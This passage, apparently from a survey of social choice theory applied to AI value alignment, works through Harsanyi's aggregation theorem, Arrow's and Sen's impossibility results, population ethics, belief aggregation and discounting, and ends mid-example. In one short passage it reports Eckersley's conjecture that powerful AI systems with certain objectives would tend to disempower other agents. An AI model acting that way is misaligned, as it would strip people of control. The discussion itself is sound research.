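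The redescription also works only if Ann or Ben minds the unfairness. Suppose a corrupt official will give the kidney to a favourite, and Ann and Ben each have an even chance of being the favourite. If they care only about their chances, they are indifferent between letting the official decide and tossing the coin. Pareto indifference then requires Cara to be indifferent too, even if she thinks corruption is unfair whether or not its victims mind.

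### Where the weights come from

Ann's weight of 0.4 came from Cara's judgment about Ann's best trip and Ben's worst, and the theorem would have allowed 0.1 or 0.9 just as well. The weight also doesn't show how much Ann matters to Cara, because a smaller weight for Ben can offset larger units:

0.4u_Ann + 0.6u_Ben = 0.4u_Ann + 0.06(10u_Ben)

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes that we can absorb the weights into the functions and write a plain sum. "Everyone has equal weight" therefore means nothing until we fix the units, for example with a normalisation rule. Economists often average people's utilities when they evaluate policies. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), this is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem can justify the equal weights only if the scales of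 the utilities already mean something.

Harsanyi thought the theorem still commits us to interpersonal comparisons. He argued that a rational and impartial person must act *as if* they compared people's utilities, just as a rational gambler must act as if they assigned probabilities. Cara's 40% does commit her to trading Ann's gains for Ben's at a particular rate. According to an online comment by the philosopher Jake Nebel, Broome goes further and holds that we compare the sizes of benefits to different people by judging which benefit counts for more. But if so, we couldn't tell whether Cara favours Ben or simply thinks he gains more.

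An extra axiom of impartiality can settle the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use one that says two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose we know that Ann in Cardiff would be exactly as well off as Ben in Amsterdam, and that they would be equally well off in Bangkok. Sending Ann to Cardiff and Ben to Bangkok then produces the same two levels as sending Ann to Bangkok and Ben to Amsterdam. Cara valued these pairs at 0.85 and 0.9, but impartiality requires a tie:

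w_Ann + 0.75w_Ben = 0.75w_Ann + w_Ben

so the two weights must be equal. The only comparisons we needed were about who is as well off as whom. Usually such comparisons don't tell us who gains more, but with Harsanyi's conditions and impartiality they do. We still have to get them from somewhere other than Ann's and Ben's choices. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, put all comparisons within and between people into a single ranking, and show that this ranking determines the merged one uniquely.

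Whatever the weights are, they have to stay the same for every decision. A city's merged function would violate Harsanyi's conditions if it gave residents extra weight in decisions about their own street. The residents' own functions can still reflect how much they care about their street.

### Shared probabilities and a common set of lotteries

When Harsanyi's conditions hold, we can coherently merge people's value functions however strongly they disagree. One demanding condition is that everyone uses the same probabilities. In the first step of the proof, Ben gets his good trip on heads in one coin toss and on tails in the other. If he thinks the coin favours heads, he isn't indifferent between the two tosses, and the proof fails. Even people who agree about a coin often disagree about how likely a new road is to reduce traffic.

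Everyone must also rank the same set of lotteries, which must include every outcome the merged function will cover. The kidney interviews suggest that people may not have settled preferences even about three pairs of patients. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* proves a version of the theorem for people who can't compare some options. The merged function is still a sum, but each utility may be an array of numbers instead of one. Some options may then remain unranked, and a system that has to choose between them would need another rule.

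The outcomes also have to be described the same way for everyone. If Ann cares whether a kidney was allocated by a coin toss and Ben doesn't, the set of outcomes has to distinguish the two cases for both of them. The more distinctions people care about, the more lotteries everyone has to rank, including some that could never take place.

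## Impossibility results for merging rankings

Ranking lotteries is demanding, and people would find it easier to rank only the outcomes. The obvious way to merge those rankings is to take a majority vote on each pair of outcomes.

### Majority cycles

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to travel together, and rank the destinations like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
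| Ben | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Cara | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Ann and Cara prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, Ann and Ben prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Ben and Cara prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Whichever destination the three of them choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two destinations first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides where they go. Training an AI model on such votes runs into the same problem, because no reward function can rank Cardiff above Bangkok, Bangkok above Amsterdam and Amsterdam above Cardiff.

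### Arrow's theorem

Other voting rules might do better. Instead of testing them one at a time, Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
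- Pareto condition: if everyone prefers A to B, the merged ranking puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the merged ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose strict preferences the merged ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. For example, majority voting fails the second, and copying Ann's ranking every time fails the last.

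The proof uses *decisive* groups. A group is decisive if the merged ranking puts A above B whenever all its members prefer A to B, whatever anyone else prefers. By the Pareto condition, the group of all people is decisive. A simplified proof, which WordDisk's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* credits to Amartya Sen and Ariel Rubinstein, shows that some single person must be decisive too.

1. Power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose the merged ranking puts Bangkok above Cardiff when only Ben prefers Bangkok and everyone else prefers Cardiff. By independence, it does so whenever people's preferences about those two places are the same. Now let Ben rank Bangkok first, Cardiff second and Amsterdam third, and let everyone else put Cardiff first. Bangkok ranks above Cardiff because of Ben, and Cardiff ranks above Amsterdam by the Pareto condition, so Bangkok ranks above Amsterdam. The others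 could have ranked Bangkok and Amsterdam either way, so Ben gets his way on this pair whatever they think. Similar steps extend his power to all the other pairs.
2. Decisive groups shrink. Suppose Ann and Ben are decisive together, and everyone has the rankings in the table. Both prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, so Bangkok ranks above Amsterdam. If Bangkok also ranks above Cardiff, Ben has got his way against both of the others. If it doesn't, Cardiff is at least level with Bangkok and therefore above Amsterdam, so Ann has got her way against both of the others. By the first step, one of them is decisive alone.

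For a larger group, we put half of its members in Ann's place, the other half in Ben's, and everyone outside the group in Cara's. Starting with the whole population, we can keep halving the decisive group until it has one member, who is a dictator.

### One rule for every population

There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so three people can have 13³ = 2,197 combinations of rankings. By Arrow's theorem, no satisfactory rule covers them all. Arrow's first paper on the subject, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, therefore limits its conclusion to methods that work for "a wide range of sets of individual orderings".

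Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a coherent merged ranking for a particular population. For example, the merged ranking for Ann, Ben and Cara could be a tie among all three destinations. This ranking is transitive, and it satisfies the Pareto condition because there is no pair on which all three people agree. Independence doesn't constrain it either, because that condition only links the result for one set of rankings to the result for another. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson wanted a ranking for people with the preferences they actually have, and Samuelson insisted that the theorem did not limit this project.

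In 1976 Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, proved similar impossibility theorems for a single set of rankings. They replaced independence with *neutrality*, which requires the merged ranking to treat A and B the same way as C and D if people's preferences between the two pairs follow the same pattern. Suppose we can move money from Ben to Ann in two possible worlds, one where Ben is rich and Ann is poor, and one where the reverse is true. Ann favours the transfer in both worlds and Ben opposes it in both, so neutrality requires the merged ranking to judge both transfers alike. Someone who wants to help the poor would favour only the first transfer, so they will reject neutrality, which the theorems depend on.

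But designers of voting systems and AI systems usually need a general rule, because they have to choose it before they know what everyone prefers. Arrow required an unrestricted domain for this reason. People also change their minds, as some participants in the kidney studies seem to have done within two weeks. Designers must therefore give up one of Arrow's conditions or collect information beyond rankings.

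### Giving up transitivity or independence

One option is to require the merged ranking to be transitive only for strict preferences, not for ties. Allan Gibbard showed that this allows only rules in which a fixed group of people hold vetoes. The merged ranking puts A above B if everyone in the group prefers A, and never does if any member prefers B. For example, a rule that declares a tie wherever Ann and Ben disagree gives each of them a veto. If millions of people each have a veto, nearly every important decision will be a tie.

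Giving up independence allows better rules, such as the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. With four options, each person's first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. Suppose Ann ranks Cardiff first, then Bangkok, Amsterdam and Dublin, while Ben and Cara both rank Bangkok first and Cardiff second. Bangkok wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points to Cardiff's 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. If Ann moves Bangkok to the bottom of her list, its score falls to 9 and Cardiff wins, although nobody has changed which of the two cities they prefer.

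Ann can therefore get Cardiff by lying about Bangkok. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that his scheme was meant for honest people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every rule that accepts any set of rankings, always produces a single winner and has at least three possible winners either gives someone an incentive to lie or has a dictator.

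People could also grade options instead of ranking them. If Ann and Ben call Bangkok "good" and Cara calls it "poor", its median grade is "good". Ranking options by median grade meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, provided that people mean the same thing by each grade. If everyone might have a different threshold for "good", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. The survey respondents spread their ratings of the same circles very differently, which suggests that people's thresholds don't match very closely.

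### Cardinal numbers and comparable units

Arrow's rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Sen proved in 1970 that measuring this strength with cardinal utilities doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless those utilities can also be compared between people.

We can see why by looking at one pair of options. Independence now requires the merged ranking of A and B to depend only on the numbers that each person gives to A and B. Suppose Ann gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. Without interpersonal comparisons, we can multiply her function by 2 and subtract 0.5, which gives A 1 and B 0. We can turn any two numbers into 1 and 0 in this way, as long as the first is larger. All that remains is the fact that she prefers A, which her ranking already contained. Her values for a third option would show more, but independence forbids using them, which is why range normalisation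 violates it. (Harsanyi's theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's, because it concerns one set of value functions at a time and allows different weights for every set.)

If units of utility are comparable across people, ranking options by the sum of everyone's utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions, even without a common zero. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that using richer, comparable information is the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

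d’Aspremont and Gevers (1976), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compare sets of axioms that differ mainly in what a planner knows about people's utilities. If the planner can compare gains but not levels, treats everyone alike and satisfies the strong Pareto condition as well as Arrow's, the sum is the only possible rule. For two people the main step is short. Suppose Ann gives plan A 4 and plan B 2, while Ben gives them 1 and 3, so that both plans total 5. Since each person's zero point is arbitrary, we can subtract 2 from Ann's numbers and 1 from Ben's:

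| Plan | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

The plans now differ only in who gets the 2, so a rule that treats people alike must rank the plans equally. The same subtraction works for any two plans with equal totals. If one plan has a higher total, the Pareto condition puts it first.

This argument for utilitarianism is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that nobody can tell who is worse off. Suppose we know that Ann's welfare is 2 and Ben's is 10, and we can either raise Ann to 5 or raise Ben to 14. The sum favours Ben, who would gain 4, while Ann would gain only 3. *Maximin*, which ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, favours Ann. It requires comparing people's levels but not their gains, and it also meets Arrow's conditions. When both levels and gains are comparable, a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers uses a few more conditions to narrow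 the choice to utilitarian rules and a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. Comparability therefore makes the utilitarian sum possible, but we need a further argument to prefer it to helping the worst off.

### Single-peaked preferences

Majority voting can also work if people's rankings are similar enough in structure. Suppose a city can spend nothing, $5 million or $10 million on a library:

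| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nothing | $5 million | $10 million |
| Ben | $10 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Cara | $5 million | $10 million | Nothing |

They all have different favourites, and Ann and Ben have opposite rankings, but the majority preferences don't form a circle. $5 million beats each of the other options by two votes to one, and $10 million beats $0 by the same margin.

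These preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that we can arrange the options in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a transitive ranking. The top option is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are ordered along the line. If the number of voters is even, we can make it odd by adding an imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking.

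Three people who disagree about what is best can thus have a coherent merged ranking if they agree on how the options are arranged along a line. The travellers whose rankings form a cycle don't agree even on this. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no arrangement of the cities along a line makes all three rankings single-peaked. A person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, but each of the three cities is some traveller's last choice.

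Agreement on a line is plausible for a budget, though the preferences of someone who wants the city to build a proper library or none at all wouldn't fit it. It is less plausible when options differ in several ways. If Ann judges kidney patients by years of life, Ben by dependents and Cara by waiting time, their rankings of three patients could easily form the same cycle as the holiday rankings. Discussion may help. List and colleagues published evidence in 2013 that it sometimes brings preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern.

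A coherent majority ranking is not necessarily utilitarian. The city would spend $5 million even if Ben and Cara cared very little about the library and the tax would ruin Ann.

### Preferences about other people's lives

So far every preference has counted, whatever it was about. This conflicts with the idea that some decisions belong to one person. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gives the example of someone who wants pink walls, which society should allow even if most people would prefer white.

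Sen's best-known illustration concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which at most one of two people will read. Let Ann be prudish and Ben not. Ann would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Ben. Ben would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of Ann having to read it. Their rankings are:

- Ann: nobody reads it, Ann reads it, Ben reads it.
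- Ben: Ann reads it, Ben reads it, nobody reads it.

If people may decide for themselves what to read, "nobody" should rank above "Ann reads it", because the two differ only in whether Ann reads it, and she would rather not. "Ben reads it" should rank above "nobody", because Ben would like to read it. But both of them prefer "Ann reads it" to "Ben reads it", so the Pareto condition ranks Ann's reading above Ben's, which completes a cycle.

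Sen proved that no rule can handle every set of individual rankings, always leave a best option, satisfy the Pareto condition, and let at least two people each decide how society ranks at least one pair of outcomes. The proof doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, and measuring people's utilities in comparable units doesn't avoid the result. A utilitarian sum with positive weights satisfies the Pareto condition and always gives a coherent ranking, so it must sometimes overrule people on their own affairs.

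Suppose Ann loses 0.5 if she reads the book and 1 if Ben does, while Ben gains 0.5 from reading it and 1 if Ann has to. If we set Ann's value for "nobody" at 1 and Ben's at 0, the sums are:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum without preferences about the other's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann reads it | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben reads it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Nobody reads it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

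A system that maximised the full sum would make Ann read a book she doesn't want to read. If we first remove each person's preferences about what the other does, Ben reads the book and Ann doesn't, as a liberal would wish. But this gives up the Pareto condition, because by their original preferences both would rather that Ann read it and Ben didn't. One could defend the full sum by saying that Ann might agree to read the book if Ben left it alone, but she could refuse that bargain, and she couldn't refuse an outcome the system imposed on her.

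### Removing hostile preferences

In 1982 Harsanyi also argued that, before adding up people's preferences, a utilitarian should correct those that result from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions. Some people would still have cruel preferences after this correction, so he would exclude preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else.

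Stuart Armstrong considers two ways of doing this in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. The first removes all preferences about other people. This would remove Ann's and Ben's wishes about each other's reading, but also the wish that strangers have basic human rights. The second removes only preferences for other people to suffer. Ann could still want to punish a thief to deter others or to give the victim retribution, but not for the sake of abstract justice. Armstrong suggests that most people might accept this compromise, because they often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's.

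He admits the line is hard to draw and asks how wanting higher status differs from wanting others to have lower status. If Ann and Ben are the only candidates for a job, "Ann gets it" and "Ben doesn't get it" describe the same outcome. Her value function gives that outcome a single number, and we can't tell from that number whether she is ambitious or spiteful. To exclude only the spite, we would need to know her reasons as well as her values.

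We would also have to judge those reasons, and people disagree about which ones are hostile. A missionary may think it kind to want others to give up their religion. Someone who wants higher taxes on the rich may call it fairness, while the rich may call it envy. Some people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if it helps nobody, and Armstrong's second option would exclude their view on this ethical question. Removing a preference means giving it a weight of zero, so the person who decides what to remove adds their own values to the sum. Harsanyi saw part of this difficulty. He noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed respecting only "legitimate" interests without giving a clear criterion for them, and wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

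This doesn't make removal worse than any alternative, since counting sadistic preferences in full is also a moral choice. If the designer asked the public which preferences to exclude, people would give conflicting answers, and merging them would require another rule.

### Population ethics and uncertain objectives

In each of these cases, people want conflicting things. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) discusses conflicts that arise when a decision affects how many people will exist, and that would remain even if we could measure and compare everyone's welfare perfectly. Eckersley argues that because of these conflicts, a system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single objective that it treats as certain.

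One theorem behind the argument comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It uses four conditions on what makes one population better than another:

- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone in a population better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make things worse.
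- Inequality aversion: take any three welfare levels and any group at the highest. If we add enough people at the lowest level, the mixed population is no better than an equal one of the same size at the middle level.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

Suppose that a million people at 100 meet the first condition, and that a billion is enough for the third:

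| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at 100 |
| 2 | 1 million people at 101 and 1 billion at 1 |
| 3 | 1.001 billion people at 2 |
| 4 | 1.001 billion people at 3 |

Population 2 is at least as good as 1 by dominance addition, 3 is at least as good as 2 by inequality aversion, and 4 is better than 3 by egalitarian dominance. So 4 is better than 1. But if a welfare of 3 counts as very low, quality implies that 1 is at least as good as 4, so no transitive ranking can meet all four conditions. Ranking by total welfare violates quality, because the total is about 3 billion in population 4 and only 100 million in population 1. Ranking by average welfare violates dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 in population 1 to about 1.1 in population 2.

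Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people wouldn't solve this, because the people who supervise the system have the same conflicting intuitions. He proposes instead that the system leave some comparisons open. At least two of the four have to stay open, because any three determine the fourth by transitivity. If only the comparison between 1 and 4 were open, the other three would still imply that 4 is better.

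Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one condition is violated with probability 1/4 or more. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems whose open-ended objectives are certain would almost always try to disempower other agents, while those with uncertain objectives would try to disempower only agents who probably threatened a wide range of objectives.

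A utilitarian can reply that one of the four conditions is false. Michael Huemer has defended the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. On this view, there can still be a correct ranking, and Arrhenius's theorem shows only that it will surprise us. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build any such conclusion into a system while people disagree so much about which one to accept. This is a good reason for caution, but it depends more on the disagreement than on the theorem.

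A system that is uncertain about its objective is also subject to the theorem if it handles that uncertainty in the standard way. It gives each possible objective a numerical value function, multiplies each by its probability and maximises the sum. The sum is itself a single function, so it must violate one of the four conditions. Eckersley suggests alternatives, such as asking for human supervision unless one option is clearly the most likely to be best. But a supervisor who finds all four conditions compelling may favour population 4 after working through the steps from 1 to 4, and population 1 when comparing the two directly.

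## Impossibility results when people differ in beliefs or patience

Merging value functions can fail even when they are all cardinal and in the same units, and everyone agrees on the ethics. Harsanyi's conditions assume that everyone uses the same probabilities, and they don't address whether a group will still want to follow today's plan in ten years. Members of real groups disagree about what will happen and differ in how much they care about the distant future.

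### Merging beliefs as well as values

In 1954 Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. In his version, each person has a utility function over outcomes and assigns their own probability to each event. They prefer the option with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. Ann and Ben can therefore want the same things from a new road and still disagree about building it, because Ann expects it to reduce traffic and Ben doesn't.

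A group whose members have different beliefs and values could combine their probabilities into one set, combine their utilities into one function, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that if a rule of this kind meets two conditions, the group's probabilities must always be those of one particular person. The first condition is that when everyone gives an event the same probability, the group does too. The second is that the group never chooses an option if there is another that everyone prefers.

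The problem remains even if we stop keeping beliefs and values apart and no longer ask for a rule that works for every population. Dropping the second requirement matters for Arrow's theorem, which allows a coherent merged ranking for a particular population. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) dropped both. He took one group of people with fixed utilities and probabilities, and looked for any expected utility maximiser that respects their unanimous preferences. The only ones he found were copies of a single member of the group. The strong Pareto condition rules out even these, because a copy of Ann ignores Ben's preference even when Ann is indifferent.

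Mongin's result requires people's utility functions and probabilities to differ enough. Roughly, nobody's utility function can be a weighted sum of the others', and the same applies to their probabilities. Without this restriction, a fairer solution may exist. Replacing expected utility with another theory of choice doesn't help much. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considered a wide class of such theories and found that consistent merging is possible only when everyone maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

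### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what goes wrong with the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back out. Their utilities are:

| | First man wins | Second man wins | No duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Second man | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | −4 | −4 | 0 |

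Suppose each man is 85% sure he will win. Each then expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer the duel. But their utilities sum to −4 whoever wins, so a merged function with equal weights ranks not fighting higher, whatever probabilities it uses.

Unequal weights satisfy the Pareto condition only if one man gets almost no weight. Suppose the merged function adopts the first man's beliefs. The duel is then worth 0.1 to him and 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 5 = −4.1 to his opponent, so the function ranks fighting higher only if the first man's weight is more than 41 times his opponent's. If losing cost each man 5.66 instead of 5, both would still just prefer to fight, but the ratio would have to be over 4,600. As the bet gets closer to break-even, the required ratio grows without limit. To match both men's preferences on every such bet, the function must give one of them no weight.

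In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) trace the problem to a conflict between the Pareto condition and *statewise dominance*, which ranks A above B if A leads to a better result however the world turns out. Calling off the duel gives a higher sum of utilities whichever man would have won, so statewise dominance opposes the duel, while the Pareto condition favors it because both men want it.

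Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement like this, in which opposite beliefs cancel opposite tastes. The two men can't both have an 85% chance of winning, and if they had similar beliefs they wouldn't fight. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the merged ranking needn't follow the men's shared preference. Howard Raiffa reached a similar view about panels of experts in 1968. Every expert may prefer A to B even though their average utilities and average probabilities together favour B, and Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

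### Requiring unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Pareto indifference only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If Ann and Ben both think a coin is fair and are both indifferent between two bets on it, the bets must also tie in the merged ranking. The condition doesn't apply to the duel.

They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when the merged utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and the merged probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. The first half is Harsanyi's formula. The second half is more surprising because the condition includes no rule for merging beliefs. To see why it holds, suppose everyone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it doesn't, so the merged ranking must rank the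 two equally and therefore also give rain a 50% probability. The rest of the proof extends this reasoning to events that people disagree about.

Equal weights give each man a 50% chance of winning the duel and make it worth −4. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour a duel, not that this result is a reason to ban duels.

The theorem doesn't specify either set of weights, and the two can differ. A city could rely mainly on engineers' beliefs about what a new road will do and on residents' values about whether that is worth having. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide who the experts are, and the theorem allows them to give one person all the weight.

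People can also agree on a probability by coincidence. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted condition may then conflict with what everyone would prefer after sharing what they know. Suppose Ann and Ben are locked out and the spare key is under one of three flowerpots. Ann knows that it isn't under the left one and Ben knows that it isn't under the right one, so each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is under the middle one. Finding the key is worth 10 to each of them, and they have time to lift only one pot. Both are indifferent between lifting the middle pot and accepting a neighbour's help, which is worth 5 for certain. The restricted condition requires the merged ranking to be indifferent too, although together they know enough to tell that the key is under the middle pot. Anyone who knew Ann's and Ben's probabilities well enough to apply the condition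 could also work this out.

The condition also doesn't apply in many cases where a difference in beliefs does no harm. Suppose Ann thinks a road has a 60% chance of reducing traffic, Ben thinks it has a 90% chance, and both want to build it. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) would count this agreement if both would still want the road at some shared probability, such as 75%. The duel fails this test because each man would need a better than five in six chance of winning, and they can't both have that. The paper treats beliefs differently from tastes because tastes can't be wrong.

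Other proposals change the form of the merged function. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society has a set of probability functions instead of one, each a weighted average of its members' probabilities. Ceron and Vergopoulos take a weighted average of two totals, the expected utilities that people calculate for themselves and an expected utility calculated for society as a whole. In the duel these are 0.2 and −4, so the average favours fighting only if the first total gets more than 95% of the weight. Neither proposal produces a merged function that both maximises expected utility in the ordinary way and respects every unanimous preference, which Mongin showed is impossible.

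### Different discount rates

Differences in patience cause similar trouble, even if everyone agrees about what will happen. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, concerns people who have to share a single stream of consumption, as a household does when it decides how much to save. Each person values the stream at

Σ δᵗu(cₜ)

where cₜ is consumption in year t, u is the person's utility function for a year's consumption, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Jackson and Yariv prove that if people's discount factors differ at all, every method of merging their functions that respects unanimous preferences is either dictatorial or time-inconsistent.

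Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, and they can have 10 units now or 13 in a year. Ann values the 13 units at 11.7, so she would wait. Ben values them at 6.5, so he would take the 10. Each of them would make the same choice if both dates were moved ten years into the future. But their average, with equal weights, changes sides:

| Years until the 10 units | Value of 10 units then | Value of 13 units a year later | Ben's share of the influence |
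|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 7 | 6.89 | 36% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.55 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 0.3% |

Ben hardly cares about anything ten years away, so the average mostly reflects Ann's wishes for that year, and they plan to wait for the 13 units. When year 10 comes, they weigh their wishes equally again, which gives them the choice in the first row of the table, and they take the 10 units, abandoning their plan although neither has changed their mind.

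In a 2011 version of the paper, Jackson and Yariv show that this *present bias* affects every weighted sum of the utilities of people who have the same u but different discount factors, as long as at least two of them have nonzero weight. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum gives year t a weight of 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists also find in individuals. An analyst who fits one value function to a household's choices could therefore mistake differences in patience between its members for inconsistency.

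Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which one participant chose payments for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Only about a third chose as if adding up the others' payoffs, while the rest also cared about how equal the payoffs were. Caring about equality doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem covers every way of merging the functions, not just sums. Majority voting doesn't either, because it leads to cycles.

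### Keeping to the original plan

Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes *stationarity*, which requires that a ranking made today stay the same if all the consumption dates move by the same amount. Ann and Ben's average fails this requirement, but they abandon their plan only because they also rank options in year 10 exactly as they did in year 0, counting the years from the new date. *Collective intertemporal choice* calls this property *time invariance* and distinguishes it from time consistency in the narrower sense that the best plan at one date remains the best at every later date. We can't tell the two properties apart in people like Ann and Ben, who each discount at a constant rate, but a group can have one without the other.

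Ann and Ben could keep to their plan by continuing to judge everything from the standpoint of year 0. In year 10 they would wait for the 13 units, as they intended. By then, though, Ben would have only 0.3% of the influence. This would hardly bother him in year 0, when he values a unit of consumption in year 10 about a thousandth as much as a unit consumed immediately. But in year 10 he will care about that year's consumption as much as he did about year 0's consumption at the time.

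*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, by the computer scientist Silviu Pitis, examines the consequences for reinforcement learning. Reward functions are usually *Markovian*, meaning that the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Pitis adds time consistency to Harsanyi's conditions and proves that no Markovian merged reward function can satisfy them all when people have different discount factors.

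If two plans begin tomorrow and only Ann prefers one to the other, the merged function has to discount the difference between them by her factor, 0.9. If only Ben has a preference, it has to discount the difference by his factor, 0.5, so no single discount factor works in both cases.

Pitis illustrates the problem with one person's conflicting aims. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two aims gives:

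| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and intends to start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up following the worst of the four plans.

The solution is to multiply each aim's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before starting work is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent works. The system has to store only one extra number for each aim, or for each person when merging several people's functions. But the reward for playing now changes from day to day even though the agent's situation stays the same, so the merged reward depends on history.

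This makes the agent consistent by letting its first day's preferences govern every later day. If each step is a new generation, people today would control everything their descendants do. Pitis proposes *historical discounting* as a compromise, which replaces a fraction of the accumulated weights with current ones at every step. He tried this on an agent that gradually comes to prefer an occasional day of play. When it replaced 10% of the weights at each step, the agent played once, worked for 14 days and then played every tenth day. Its later preferences eventually affected the schedule, which was still worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.2 by the first day's standards.

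Pitis also asks whether there might be a correct discount rate that we should apply to everyone. Applying one would remove the conflict, but the merged function would then represent how patient people ought to be instead of how patient they are.

### Weights that follow predictions

Weights also have to change over time if we want to respect the unanimous preferences of people with different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of two people, here called Ann and Ben, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Ben is 90% sure that it will look green.

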